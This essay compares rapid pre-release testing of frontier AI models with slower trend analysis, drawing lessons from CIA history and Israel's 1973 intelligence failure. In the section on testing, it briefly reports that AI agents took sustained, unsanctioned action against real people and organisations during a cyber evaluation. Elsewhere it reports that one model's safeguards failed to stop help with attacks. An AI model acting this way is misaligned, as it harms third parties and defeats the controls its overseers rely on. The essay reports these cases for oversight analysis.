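# Fast assessment and slow analysis in government and independent monitoring of frontier AI

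## The two kinds of monitoring and why they compete

Several governments and a few independent organisations employ specialists to examine the most capable general-purpose AI models and report on the dangers they may pose. These bodies do two kinds of work. In a rapid assessment, they test one new model or investigate one event within days or a few weeks, in time to inform an immediate decision. Strategic analysis takes months and examines trends, causes and consequences across many models, such as how quickly a dangerous ability is growing and what a government should prepare for. The two compete because they need the same scarce specialists. Intelligence agencies have argued over a similar division of labour since the 1940s, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

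### Eight days in July 2026

Between 8 and 16 July 2026, four companies launched frontier models, meaning models among the most capable at the time. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis listed them in *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 came first, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 followed within two days, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July.

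Kimi K3 was the awkward model because it ranked third on the firm's overall index and Moonshot planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by 27 July. Once weights are public, anyone can copy them, so they can't be recalled. The politics were awkward too. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes a week in which the US and Chinese governments argued over whose models other countries should use.

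A minister would want to know whether Kimi K3 could help someone break into a hospital's computers. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model jointly and wrote their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) before its weights were released, so within eleven days of launch. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, they found that the model was well behind the leading US models at offensive hacking but ahead of other open-weight models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

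In a hypothetical smaller body, four researchers begin a six-month study in May on how fast hacking ability passes from closed models to open ones. On 8 July the director borrows two of them to test Grok 4.5. They know the cyber tests best, so they stay on for GPT-5.6, and on 16 July the other two join them for Kimi K3. Nobody cancels the study, but the launches continue. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, dates Anthropic's Opus 5 to 24 July, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 3 September, and new models from both companies to 22 September. In November, when the study was due to finish, the researchers have only drafts.

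The staffing in that story is invented, but it illustrates crowding out, in which urgent short tasks take the staff time meant for longer work. The minister's office rings the same day if the answer on Kimi K3 is late, but probably nobody rings if the study is three weeks late. Crowding out need not stop all the longer work. On its website, the real UK AI Security Institute lists its 23 July post on international best practice in evaluation beside the Kimi K3 assessment.

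### Speed, range and depth

How quickly an organisation produces a report, how far ahead the report looks and how much research supports it can vary independently, although people often use "strategic" for anything slow, long-range or thorough. Somebody can write a forecast of AI in 2035 in an afternoon, with no research. In 1942, American analysts compiled very detailed studies of North African ports and railways for an invasion that was months away, and those studies contained no forecasts.

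Heidenrich (2007) complained about this confusion in *The State of Strategic Intelligence*, published in the CIA's own journal. When he asked people what strategic intelligence was, a typical reply was a long-range forecast. He defined it as the intelligence needed to create and carry out a strategy, and he thought the best Cold War work was timely as well as strategic. A body that wants "more strategic work" might lack either forecasts or people who know the subject well, and hiring forecasters won't fix the second problem.

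It also means that a fast product can be deep if somebody did the research beforehand. Model testing depends almost entirely on such earlier research.

### What testing a model involves

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the evaluation routine of the UK's AI Security Institute. It dates from before February 2025, when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute. Evaluators begin with a risk model, a written account of how an ability could lead to harm, such as how coding skill could lead to an attack on critical infrastructure. Without one, they can't turn a test score into a judgment about danger.

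They then build tasks along that path. In one common format, they hide a "flag" in a target computer system and ask the model, equipped with software tools, to find it, so scoring is automatic. Open-ended questions are harder to set up because experts have to write a marking scheme, a second AI model applies it, and the evaluators check its marks against those of human experts. The evaluators also need baselines, so they give the same tasks to older models or to people.

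All of this can happen before the new model exists. Once evaluators have access, they begin elicitation, which means trying to draw out everything the model can do. They rewrite prompts, change settings, add tools, train the model further on the subject and try to bypass its safeguards. Then they run the tests, score them, check the results and interpret them against the risk model.

The institute sorted its tests into three tiers:

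- Light, automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report.
- Standard tests added elicitation by hand and some expert probing, and took one to two weeks.
- The most intensive tests could take several weeks. They involved full expert attacks on the model and sometimes "uplift" studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search.

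A worrying or surprising result in one tier triggered the next. If a light test wrongly finds nothing, nobody runs the deeper one. The institute acknowledged this weakness as an open question.

Some of these steps are easy to speed up. More computers shorten the runs, and the AI Security Institute has released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. Elicitation is much harder to hurry because it has no natural end. The institute admitted that it was still far from being able to claim that it had reached the most that a determined user could extract. If evaluators stop before they have drawn out a strong model's abilities, it can get the same score as a weak one. Studies with human subjects cannot be shortened below a minimum length. Securing the test environment also takes time, and it matters because the institute has disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned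 action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation.

Risk models and good tasks also take a long time to develop, but evaluators can do this work early. To cope with time pressure, the institute designed and reviewed its experiments and drafted the form of the report before it received the model. Fast assessment in launch week therefore depends on months of slower preparation. If launches take up the time of the people who build the tests, the next assessments also get worse, and this is harder to notice than a missing study.

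### Who does the watching

The UK institute is a directorate of the British science and technology department and dates from November 2023. It tests models before the public can use them, which is called pre-deployment testing. It has no legal power to demand models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, so it depends on developers' goodwill. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute does have direct access to the government, and it addressed a letter to the Prime Minister on 29 November (AI Security Institute, 2026).

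CAISI, the UK institute's American counterpart, is part of the standards agency NIST and also works largely by agreement with developers. In August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) mentioned a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release, which could give the US government a more formal role. The European Union's AI Office has a stronger legal position because the EU's AI Act lets it demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and fine their providers. METR, an American non-profit, has no official powers. It is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time, and it has had less and less time to run its tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bodies like the UK institute in ten other countries.

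Depending on developers' goodwill probably pushes a monitoring body to work fast. If developers can shut it out, it has a strong reason to be useful on their timetable.

### The vocabulary of intelligence

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who had worked in America's wartime intelligence service, published *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* in 1949. *Analysis and Policy* (Davis, 1992) calls it probably the most influential book ever written on US intelligence analysis. *The Content of Intelligence*, a condensed text in the CIA's declassified files, sets out the three elements into which Kent divided the subject.

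The basic descriptive element is an encyclopedia of ports, populations, armies and political systems. The current reportorial element keeps it up to date, because "description involves stopping the clock and the clock cannot be stopped". The speculative-evaluative element concerns the future, especially what another state could do and is likely to do. For AI, the first would be a record of existing models and their abilities, the second would cover this week's launch, and the third would be an estimate of what models will be able to do next year and who might misuse them.

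Kent called the forward-looking element the most important, but he did not think reporting competed with it. He saw reporting as a "bridge" between past and future, since a forecaster needs to start from the latest known position. He also insisted that an analyst cannot calculate a country's power without first specifying the adversary, the time, the place and the probable means. In much the same way, a risk model supplies the context needed to interpret a test score.

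Agencies turned the scheme into products. Current intelligence is daily reporting on the latest events, with brief comment, and its best-known American form is the President's Daily Brief. A National Intelligence Estimate is a formal joint judgment by the US intelligence agencies on a large question, usually about the future. Analysts may attach signposts to such a judgment, which are observable signs, named in advance, that it needs revising. A post-mortem is an official or scholarly inquiry into why an organisation misjudged a situation or did not warn of it.

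Warning can be tactical or strategic. Tactical warning is notice that a particular event is about to happen, such as the public release on the 27th of a model that can write working attacks. Strategic warning is notice that the level or kind of threat has changed enough to call for different preparation, as when freely available models start catching up with closed ones faster than before. In *Truth to Power?*, Schmitt suggests judging warnings by whether the government was at the right level of readiness, rather than by whether an event surprised it. That seems a fairer test for AI as well, since nobody can foresee every release.

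### The case for speed

Five to eight notable releases a month seems a reasonable estimate of how many models there are to assess, but the number depends on what counts. 新智元 counted 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 1 January and 22 September 2026, plus at least 28 from ten Chinese developers. That is nearly five a month, without Google, Meta or SpaceXAI. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) lists 55 releases from ten major labs between January and July, or about eight a month, but software compiled that count from a public tracker, so it is less reliable. Tunguz (2026), in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, counts about twenty a month from a much broader catalogue. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses a narrower definition, reserving "frontier" for models that were in the top ten by training compute when they came out.

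Even a light assessment takes one to two weeks, so a body that tested every model would always have one or two assessments running at five models a month, and two to four at eight. Testing only models that take the outright lead on benchmarks would reduce the load, since by July 2026 that happened roughly every 28 days on Keenable's figures. But this rule would have excluded Kimi K3, which entered in third place, and governments still needed an answer about it.

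Findings about a particular model also become outdated. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that AI models have a half-life of six weeks in use, based on data from Vercel, a web-hosting company. If that means a model's share of traffic halves every six weeks, about a twentieth remains after six months, and a six-month study of one model would describe something most of Vercel's customers had stopped using. I expect this argument is weaker for misuse, because a criminal who has downloaded an open model can keep using it.

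Decisions also can't wait for slow analysis to finish. Moonshot planned to release the weights on 27 July, whatever stage the analysts had reached. Schmitt argues more generally that officials have always wanted the latest information and always will, and that analysts can add something news channels can't by judging whether first reports are reliable and working out what to find out next. He also doubts that the time would be better spent on long estimates, because their record at prediction is poor. His sharpest example is the 1962 estimate on Cuba, in which Kent's own office judged, weeks before the missile crisis, that Moscow would not put offensive missiles on the island. Kent afterwards maintained that his view of what was sensible for the Soviets had been right. If long-range work is often wrong, the real problem is that people expect too much of it, not that daily reporting crowds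 it out.

### The case for depth

Schmitt's objection has less force against strategic analysis that measures a trend than against analysis that guesses at a leader's intentions. For example, Kimi K3 was found to trail the leading US models, but whether this is reassuring depends on how long such a lag usually lasts, and tests of Kimi K3 alone cannot show that. The AI Security Institute compared open and closed models over a longer period. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed at cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier, while through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap holds, hacking abilities that only closed models had in July 2026 will be free to download between November and February, which gives ministers a period to plan around. The comparison was possible only because of a long series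 of quick tests of individual models.

Without that kind of frame, analysts tend to overreact to the latest information. The Church Committee, a US Senate investigation of 1975–76, called this "incremental analysis" in a passage that Schmitt quotes. It said that analysts hurrying through the day's intelligence traffic fixed on the newest item and lost sight of the accumulated evidence. A body that tests five models a month could easily do the same with benchmark scores.

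The other argument is that daily deadlines keep analysts from developing real expertise. Heidenrich made it when about half of US intelligence analysts had under five years' experience, and he held that such expertise comes from long study across several disciplines. His best example is a group of economists at the American embassy in London who studied German industry closely enough to direct Allied bombers first at fighter-aircraft factories and then at oil production. The resulting fuel shortage all but grounded the German air force. But the economists were quite young and did this work in the middle of a war, so the case is better evidence for sustained attention to one subject than for long careers.

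That distinction is useful in AI, where almost no one has had a long career in model evaluation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes technical progress as outpacing many of the frameworks for evaluating and governing it, so people who could build better frameworks are in short supply. Someone who has spent two uninterrupted years studying how models assist hackers may be among the most experienced people available, and is also the first person a director will want when the next model arrives.

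## The CIA's division between daily reporting and long-range work

American intelligence first gave both kinds of work to one small staff. In February 1946 the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's forerunner, set up a Central Reports Staff that was eventually meant to write national estimates. President Truman mostly wanted a daily summary of current intelligence, so the staff began with that. According to *General Walter Bedell Smith as Director of Central Intelligence*, an internal CIA history (Montague, 1971), it never produced an estimate. Montague, who had run the staff, blamed other departments for not lending him people with enough experience to write one. He may have been right, but more experienced people would still have had to produce Truman's summary every day.

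### Three offices after Korea

The next arrangement was bigger but not much better. According to an internal CIA history, a single Office of Reports and Estimates handled current intelligence, estimates, basic reference work, and scientific, technical and economic intelligence. A central staff directed everything the office wrote until July 1947. Once that staff had gone, each branch chief did as he liked, and the office drifted into current and descriptive reporting. Some of this reporting answered new requests, but Montague also thought that the analysts were inexperienced and could manage little more than short descriptive pieces, a problem that extra time wouldn't have fixed.

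North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 without a clear warning from the CIA, and in October General Walter Bedell Smith took over as director. In *The Significance of Walter Bedell Smith as Director of Central Intelligence*, Dujmovic recounts that Smith told his first staff meeting it would be interesting to see how many of those present were still there in a few months. The National Security Council had ordered a radical reorganisation in July 1949, but Smith's predecessor had complied only on paper. The war made the reorganisation more urgent, and Smith had the standing to carry it out.

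He divided most of the analytic work among three offices:

- The Office of Current Intelligence wrote daily reports for the president and senior officials.
- The Office of National Estimates worked on the National Intelligence Estimates, under a small board. The board and the office both reported to Smith.
- The Office of Research and Reports did basic economic and geographic research.

The division was attractive because analysts in the estimates office had no daily bulletin to fill. Truman was delighted with the bulletin and told Smith he had "hit the jackpot". But the two offices seem to have got on badly. Montague titled a section of his history "Bad Blood Between OCI and ONE", using the offices' initials.

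Separation also had a drawback. The estimates office had its own staff and direct access to the director when it misjudged Soviet intentions in Cuba in September 1962. In *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?*, Brown (2020) partly blames the separation, arguing that Kent's analysts were so far from policymaking that they missed how threatening the American missiles in Turkey looked to Khrushchev, who meant his own missiles as an answer. That explanation may be too simple, since an analyst could know all about Turkey and still misjudge whether Khrushchev would take such a gamble. But Willmoore Kendall, Kent's sharpest critic, had raised a related problem in 1949, arguing that Kent's method suited simple predictions and did badly where the outcome depended on several interacting factors. Moscow's actions in Cuba depended partly on Washington's, and the estimators were supposed to keep away from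 Washington's plans.

### How the separation wore away

In 1973 the CIA closed the Office of National Estimates and gave its work to individual national intelligence officers, who had to borrow drafters from offices that also did daily work. In 1976 the Church Committee, as Schmitt quotes it, found that current intelligence took up many of the resources of the Directorate of Intelligence, the agency's analytic arm, and that fewer were going to in-depth work.

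After the Cold War, several changes pushed the CIA further toward daily reporting. Robert Gates, director from 1991 to 1993, wanted analysts "down in the trenches" with policymakers because he thought they couldn't otherwise know what would be useful. This dealt with the isolation that Brown complains about, but Heidenrich thinks it went too far and let officials' daily wants set the agenda. Congress and the White House also funded fewer analysts. *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, Davis's 2002 paper for the agency's Sherman Kent Center, reports that by the middle to late 1990s analysts were fewer, less experienced and more likely to switch subjects, and they wrote many fewer in-depth studies. More of them worked on terrorism, weapons proliferation and organised crime, which left regional and country coverage thin.

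Heidenrich cites a survey of hundreds of analysts that a fellow at the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published in 2005. One analyst remembered separate groups for current reporting and longer work. Some of that separation remained, the analyst said, but nearly everyone now did current production, and the analyst couldn't say exactly what had happened. Robert Hutchings, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, the successor to Kent's office, worried that even the council's staff had become too involved in helping with the president's morning briefing.

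### How a long study slips

The crowding out of long-range work usually starts with a reasonable request. An official has a meeting tomorrow and wants a specific fact that will prevent an unpleasant surprise. Heidenrich observes that for such officials, the "long term" is often months, weeks or days. The official gives up nothing by asking and doesn't see what work the analyst sets aside to answer. Cardillo (2010) also expected intelligence agencies to get no more analysts for ten years while their customers' requirements kept growing.

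Managers in the survey disagreed about whether customers want longer papers. One said that his customers liked them because they gave context, while another had never met a customer who wanted more to read. Even customers who like long papers rarely need them at short notice.

The manager then gives the request to whoever knows the subject best, quite likely the person writing the long study of it. Suppose the study needs 480 hours of work. An analyst who can give it 60 percent of a 40-hour week finishes in 20 weeks. At 25 percent it takes 48 weeks, and at 20 percent it takes 60, though every week the manager can truthfully report that the study is still under way. These figures exclude the time lost getting back into the work after each interruption and rewriting early chapters when events make them out of date.

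Davis also noticed that leaders always seem to make clearer what analysts should do more of than what they should do less of. If a director asks for more long-range work and cancels nothing, the analysts have to find the hours themselves, and they won't take them from the daily brief.

Analysts also learn which work is rewarded. Heidenrich quotes the commission that investigated the Iraq weapons intelligence, which found that agencies often rewarded analysts for the number of pieces they produced rather than for depth or quality. One analyst in the survey complained that a colleague's single paragraph in a daily brief would earn more recognition than a 12-page paper. Another worked in a group whose managers gave a $5,000 "team award" to the one man who had published the most.

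After enough years of putting daily reporting first, an office lacks the skill for long-range work as well as the time, so freeing up time won't by itself produce good long studies. In 2006 Michael Hayden told Congress that for every ten CIA analysts with less than four years' experience, only one had more than ten years'. Carl Ford, a former head of intelligence at the State Department, thought the agencies had neglected strategic work for so long that most analysts no longer knew how to do it.

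### How much time was lost

The best-known figure comes from a single analyst in the survey, who recalled having 60 percent of working time for long-term products about 15 years earlier and now had between 20 and 25 percent. That drop may reflect changes in the analyst's job as well as in the agency. Other answers varied a good deal. One analyst had about 30 percent for self-initiated work, another could have found 20 percent for longer pieces but saw no reason to bother, and a third, with a "slow desk," had perhaps 60 percent or more. Most interviewees named time as one of their greatest constraints, but a minority said they had enough.

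Timesheets, or even a yearly count of long studies per analyst, would be better evidence. Neither Heidenrich nor Davis gives such figures, and the Church Committee says only "much of the resources." Heidenrich also mentions supervisors who believe the agencies do more strategic work than people report, and a proper count could show whether they are right.

The dates don't quite fit the story of decline. The analyst who gave the 60 percent figure was remembering roughly 1990, but the Church Committee had complained about current intelligence in 1976, and a daily summary had displaced the Central Reports Staff's estimates in 1946. Perhaps the pressure eased in the 1980s and then returned, or perhaps each generation imagines that the last one had more time to think. The fall in long-range work after the Cold War is fairly believable, since the staff cuts, Davis's account and most of the interviews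 support it, but its size is mostly guesswork.

A missing study does not prove that daily reporting crowded it out, either. The US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on terrorism in 1995, gave it a perfunctory update in 1997, and produced no new one before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission connected this gap with the shift from a university culture to a newsroom culture. Schmitt suspects that the analysts simply thought little had changed since 1995. If so, with more time they would probably have reissued the same estimate.

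### Six inquiries in the 1990s

Davis reviewed six post-mortems and reform studies from 1996 to 1998, and most called for more depth. Retired Admiral David Jeremiah investigated why the agencies had failed to anticipate India's nuclear tests in May 1998. He attributed the failure partly to a shortage of expert analysts and wanted more coverage of South Asian nuclear developments. Expertise matters even for catching a single event, because someone who doesn't know how a nuclear programme normally behaves can read a fresh report without seeing what is odd about it.

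In the same year, a commission under Donald Rumsfeld studied the ballistic missile threat and made a similar complaint about the loss of experienced scientists and engineers, but it said more about how to protect analysts' time. The commissioners argued that if missiles were one of a hundred or more high priorities, work on them would be put off whenever a crisis came. They said warning required long studies by "a dedicated cadre of analysts with access to collection resources", meaning people who could also have satellites and agents assigned to their questions. The commissioners wanted officials to moderate their short-term demands. Failing that, they wanted extra money to keep the long-term work going.

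Two of the 1996 studies concentrated on careers. The Commission on the Roles and Capabilities of the US Intelligence Community, which Congress had set up, described an analyst sent to brief a senior policymaker on "country x". The policymaker may have lived there and may talk to its officials every day, while the analyst may never have visited. The commissioners wanted analysts to travel, study languages and win promotion without becoming managers. The Twentieth Century Fund's task force agreed about careers and also wanted to double the budget for analysis, even if the money had to come from collection. This was less expensive than it sounds, because analysts' salaries were a small part of the intelligence budget.

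The staff of the House intelligence committee viewed short-term work more favourably. In their 1996 study, they praised the CIA's centres for terrorism, narcotics and weapons proliferation, where analysts directly supported collection and operations. They thought this was a good use of people on critical, enduring problems. Close support needn't mean shallow reporting, because an analyst can spend years on one terrorist network while answering questions about it every day.

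The six studies from these three years are not quite independent findings, because they covered the same agencies during the same staff cuts. Jeremiah also started from a failure, where an investigator naturally asks which expert was missing, and nobody appoints a similar inquiry into the days when the daily brief was useful.

The CIA acted on some of the advice. It expanded its in-depth projects, and in 2000 it opened the Sherman Kent School for new analysts and created a senior career track for people who didn't want to manage. After 11 September 2001 it moved a large part of its analytic staff into counter-terrorism and paused some of these measures. That decision is hard to fault, but while the reforms Davis lists had improved training and careers, none of them protected a group of analysts from being reassigned in an emergency, as the Rumsfeld commissioners had wanted for analysts working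 on missiles.

### Should outsiders do the long-range work?

The Council on Foreign Relations task force (1996) disagreed with most of this. It thought intelligence analysts had no comparative advantage over universities and private firms in the long-term analysis of familiar subjects and broad trends, where secret information matters less. It thought analysts were more useful on immediate questions, because they might know something nobody else knew and because officials were paying attention. The task force therefore wanted fewer and shorter long-term estimates. But it didn't want analysts to chase every request, and one of its ideas was that a department asking for something new should name an existing request it would give up.

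On a "familiar" subject such as Japan's long-term growth, a university economist can do as well as a CIA analyst and may have been studying it for longer, but the economist can't see satellite pictures of a missile test site. The Rumsfeld commissioners were asking for slow work on the kind of subject where secret information helps, so the two groups contradict each other less than it first appears.

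The claim about current intelligence should also be narrowed. Television will report most news before the agencies do, and checking first reports, which Schmitt values, requires people who already know the subject. If those people all work in universities, there must be a way to reach them quickly. The task force anticipated this and suggested a reserve corps of academics and former intelligence officers who could be called on in a crisis.

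One of its members, the political scientist Richard Betts, objected to downgrading estimates. He wrote that an estimate makes agencies confront each other's arguments, and that officials whose policy contradicts it should at least have to explain why. A professor's book, however good, can't do that. Betts's main example was Vietnam, where most estimates pointed to reasons American strategy would fail. Successive administrations ignored them, so the example is better evidence that the estimates were good than that they had influence.

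The task force's argument seems to favour rapid assessment for an AI oversight body with access to unreleased models. Outsiders can chart computing power and public benchmark scores, as Epoch AI already does, but they usually can't test a model before its developer releases it. If a developer offers ten government researchers three weeks with a new model, they would do better to spend that time testing it than charting public data.

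But private results accumulate. Outsiders may be able to check the result of a single pre-release test a few weeks later, when the model goes on sale. Thirty such tests over three years, using comparable tasks and perhaps versions without safeguards, would make a record that outsiders could not reconstruct, because developers withdraw old models and don't normally sell versions without safeguards. Studying that record is slow, long-range work that only the oversight body can do. The comparative-advantage argument therefore supports leaving public trends to outsiders, but not giving up strategic analysis altogether.

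In practice, somebody has to run the same tasks each time and store the results properly, which competes with launch-week work. Access can also end. If OpenAI and Anthropic do withhold new models from the UK institute, as reported, a body that had specialised in pre-release tests could test only the models everyone else can test. It would still have its old results if staff had made time to keep them in order.

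## Israel's failure to warn of the October 1973 war

Most complaints about the CIA were that its analysts had too little time for long-range work. Israeli military intelligence, by contrast, had a long-range judgment about Egypt in 1973 that several years of good reporting had supported, but its leaders explained away new information that contradicted it. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon on 6 October, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Israel had started calling up its reserve soldiers only a few hours earlier. It won after 19 days of fighting, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers died.

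### The conception

Israelis call the judgment "the conception". The Agranat Commission (1974), the state inquiry into the war, described its two parts. The first was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force at its airfields. In practice, Egypt would need advanced strike aircraft or surface-to-surface missiles from the Soviet bloc. The second was that Syria would not launch an all-out attack unless Egypt did too.

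This was a sensible view when analysts formed it. Israel had captured the Sinai peninsula in 1967, and reliable sources indicated that the Egyptians themselves doubted they could retake it while Israel controlled the air. Each threat that President Anwar Sadat failed to carry out also made the conception look better. He had announced, for example, that 1971 would be the year of decision, and it passed without a war.

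In 1972 Sadat changed his plan to a limited war, in which his army would take a small part of Sinai under the cover of improved air defences and so force negotiations over the rest. He did not need the aircraft or the missiles for that. Zvi Zamir, who headed the foreign intelligence service Mossad, later said that he had passed on information about the new strategy, but Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, denied it. Either way, Zeira's analysts went on treating Egypt's lack of these weapons as proof that it would wait.

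Zeira had also promised the army enough warning to call up its reserves in an orderly way. His officers expected at least 48 hours, according to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013). Because the army relied on this promise, it had no detailed plan for the regular troops to hold both fronts alone.

### Eleven days of warnings

The Brookings Institution's *Enigma* describes how King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a guesthouse near Tel Aviv on 25 September and warned Prime Minister Golda Meir that Egypt and Syria were planning an attack. Meanwhile, Syria was moving tanks and artillery towards the Golan Heights. Israeli analysts called the deployment defensive. This was plausible, because Syria had recently lost 13 aircraft in an air battle with Israel and might have feared an Israeli attack.

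Egypt massed troops along the Suez Canal on a scale that the commission called unprecedented. The analysts said that Egypt was holding an exercise, as it had in earlier years. They kept this view even after reports that Egyptian soldiers had permission to break the Ramadan fast.

The heads of intelligence in the navy and in the army's Northern Command disagreed, each concluding that the forces opposite them were preparing for war. They saw fewer secret reports than Zeira's research department did, which may have helped, because they had to judge by the ships and tanks. Neither assessment reached the country's leaders. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that another intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack.

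On the night of 4 October, Israel intercepted news that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria. Zeira later testified that this troubled him because he couldn't explain it. The commission found that his branch's confidence began to weaken only on the morning of 5 October, and even then its summary rated war as "low probability" and "lower than low".

Nobody attached a number to those words. According to Ynetnews, David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, testified that "slim chances" meant "will not happen" in the army's terminology. He agreed that the probability was low but thought it was the highest since 1967. A minister who heard only "low" could not have known whether that meant a one per cent chance or a fifteen per cent chance.

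Zeira had a way to test the conception. Israel had hidden battery-powered listening devices inside Egypt, and he told the commission that they were his insurance in case the analysts were wrong. But the devices ran for only a few hours in the days before the war. Historians and former officers say that Zeira refused to use them earlier because he saw no imminent attack and didn't want to put them at risk, though he denies this. When he reported nothing unusual from the devices, the country's leaders took it as another reason for calm. If the critics are right, Zeira controlled the evidence that could have refuted his judgment, and relied on that same judgment to decide he didn't need it.

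A report from one spy finally changed minds. Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian who worked for Mossad, met Zamir in London on the night of 5 October and told him that war was coming. At about 4.30 the next morning, Zeira notified the army that the attack would begin at 18.00. It began at 14.00, so the army had nine and a half hours of warning instead of 48.

### Two inquiries

The next night, according to Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*, a minister asked the cabinet why the reserves had been so late. In its interim report of April 1974, the Agranat Commission gave three reasons for the intelligence failure. Military intelligence had kept relying on a conception that was already obsolete, Zeira had no grounds for his absolute promise of warning, and his analysts had misread numerous reports in the final days.

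The commission called for the removal of Zeira, his research chief Arye Shalev, and Elazar. Zeira had held his post for only a year and had inherited the conception. Shalev had worked there since 1967 and told the commission that he reassessed the conception from time to time. He may have sincerely believed this, but his evaluations in his department's documents never departed from the conception.

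The commission thought Elazar should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of the week and a large one by Friday 5 October, even if Arab intentions were still unclear. The forces across the border were visible, and he could have responded to them without knowing what Sadat was thinking.

The commission also objected that only one body in the country assessed intelligence, and it wanted Mossad, the foreign ministry and the regional commands to do more assessment. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* points out that one member, Yigael Yadin, had recommended something similar in 1963. He may therefore have favored this remedy before the inquiry began, which is a reason to be cautious about it, but warnings were still ignored.

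The American post-mortem of December 1973 found that the intelligence had been "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate", while the analysts' conclusions were "quite simply, obviously, and starkly" wrong. On 29 September the CIA had circulated a report of a Syrian plan for an assault by at least four divisions, but its bulletin of 6 October said that a military adventure would be suicidal for Syria's president. Even after news of the fighting arrived, the committee responsible for warning could find no hard evidence of a major coordinated offensive.

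William Colby, the CIA's director, told Henry Kissinger in the CIA's *Critique of Middle East Crisis* (1973) that many analysts had developed a "conceptual framework" that shut out fairly good evidence. This resembles the Israeli failure, but the American one had other causes too. A National Intelligence Estimate of 17 May had said that if Egypt attacked, it would do so despite the military consequences, not in the hope of military gains. This was close to Sadat's actual reasoning. No one asked for another estimate until 30 September, and the war began before it was finished. The CIA had also just closed its Office of National Estimates, and some of its best Middle East analysts had moved to other jobs, which left too few experienced people to apply the May estimate to new reports.

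American agencies also accepted the Israeli view that the troop movements were an exercise and passed it back to Israel, where it looked like confirmation (Bar, 2025, *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown*). Kissinger had private warnings from the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, but according to his staffer William Quandt, he didn't share them with Colby. In February 1974, Kissinger thanked Colby for a "dispassionately candid" post-mortem (Kissinger, 1974).

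### The alarm in the spring

In the spring of 1973, a few months before the war, Elazar predicted an Egyptian attack and the army mobilised under the codename Blue-White. Military intelligence disagreed with him, and no attack came. In Small Wars Journal's *The Negative and the Print* (2026), Konstantinos Nizamis, a retired Greek intelligence officer, gives the cost only as "millions". He argues that the embarrassment damaged later warnings and made a second mobilisation within months intolerable.

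According to Richard Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Elazar lost standing by being wrong in May, while the intelligence officers gained it by being right. He complained that he could no longer argue effectively against them.

This may not have made the difference in October. Betts heard the story privately from another scholar, and Elazar, who lost his job over the war, had an interest in saying that nobody would listen to him. The commission did not mention the spring mobilisation in its three reasons. Zeira had been confident before the mobilisation too, so the conception is probably enough to explain his behaviour. Elazar's behaviour is harder to explain, because he thought the danger was rising but didn't ask for even a partial mobilisation. The memory of spring seems more likely to have affected him.

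It is also not clear that the alarm was false. One historian in the CIA volume thinks that Sadat staged the scare to dull Israeli reactions, while another says that negotiations seemed to have averted a real attack. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim's more general point that if analysts predict a war and the attacker calls it off because he has lost surprise, their correct prediction looks just like a mistake.

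### The price of each remedy

Betts concluded that no reform could eliminate failures of this kind. The evidence is usually ambiguous, leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it, and each remedy has drawbacks. If analysts plan for the worst case and warn sooner, they will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and after several false alarms people react more slowly to the next warning.

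Suppose, for illustration, that a surprise attack does a hundred times as much harm as an unnecessary mobilisation, and that mobilising would prevent all of that harm. A government should then mobilise whenever the chance of war is above one per cent. If it mobilises every time the chance is five per cent, it is acting sensibly, but about 19 in 20 of its mobilisations will be unnecessary. Few ministers or chiefs of staff would keep their jobs with that record. An analyst who always predicts peace will look much better. In a story Betts repeats, a British official "was only wrong twice" between 1903 and 1950 by denying every prediction of war.

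Reorganisation also has limits. Betts compared the changes proposed for Israel, such as a central evaluation unit and a civilian intelligence agency, with their American equivalents. The United States already had most of these, and it misjudged the same war. He also compared October 1973 with the Cyprus crisis of 1974, when American officials paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. In October 1973 the finished analysis was wrong, and people trusted it over the reports. Always favouring raw reports, or always favouring finished analysis, would have failed in one of the two crises.

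Israel's correction caused problems of its own. Amos Yadlin, a later head of military intelligence, said in 2013 that the trauma of 1973 had kept the service fixed on warning of war for decades, neglecting the intelligence needed to fight one, and had made its analysts overcautious. When Sadat flew to Israel in 1977 to begin making peace, military intelligence still thought the visit might be a deception.

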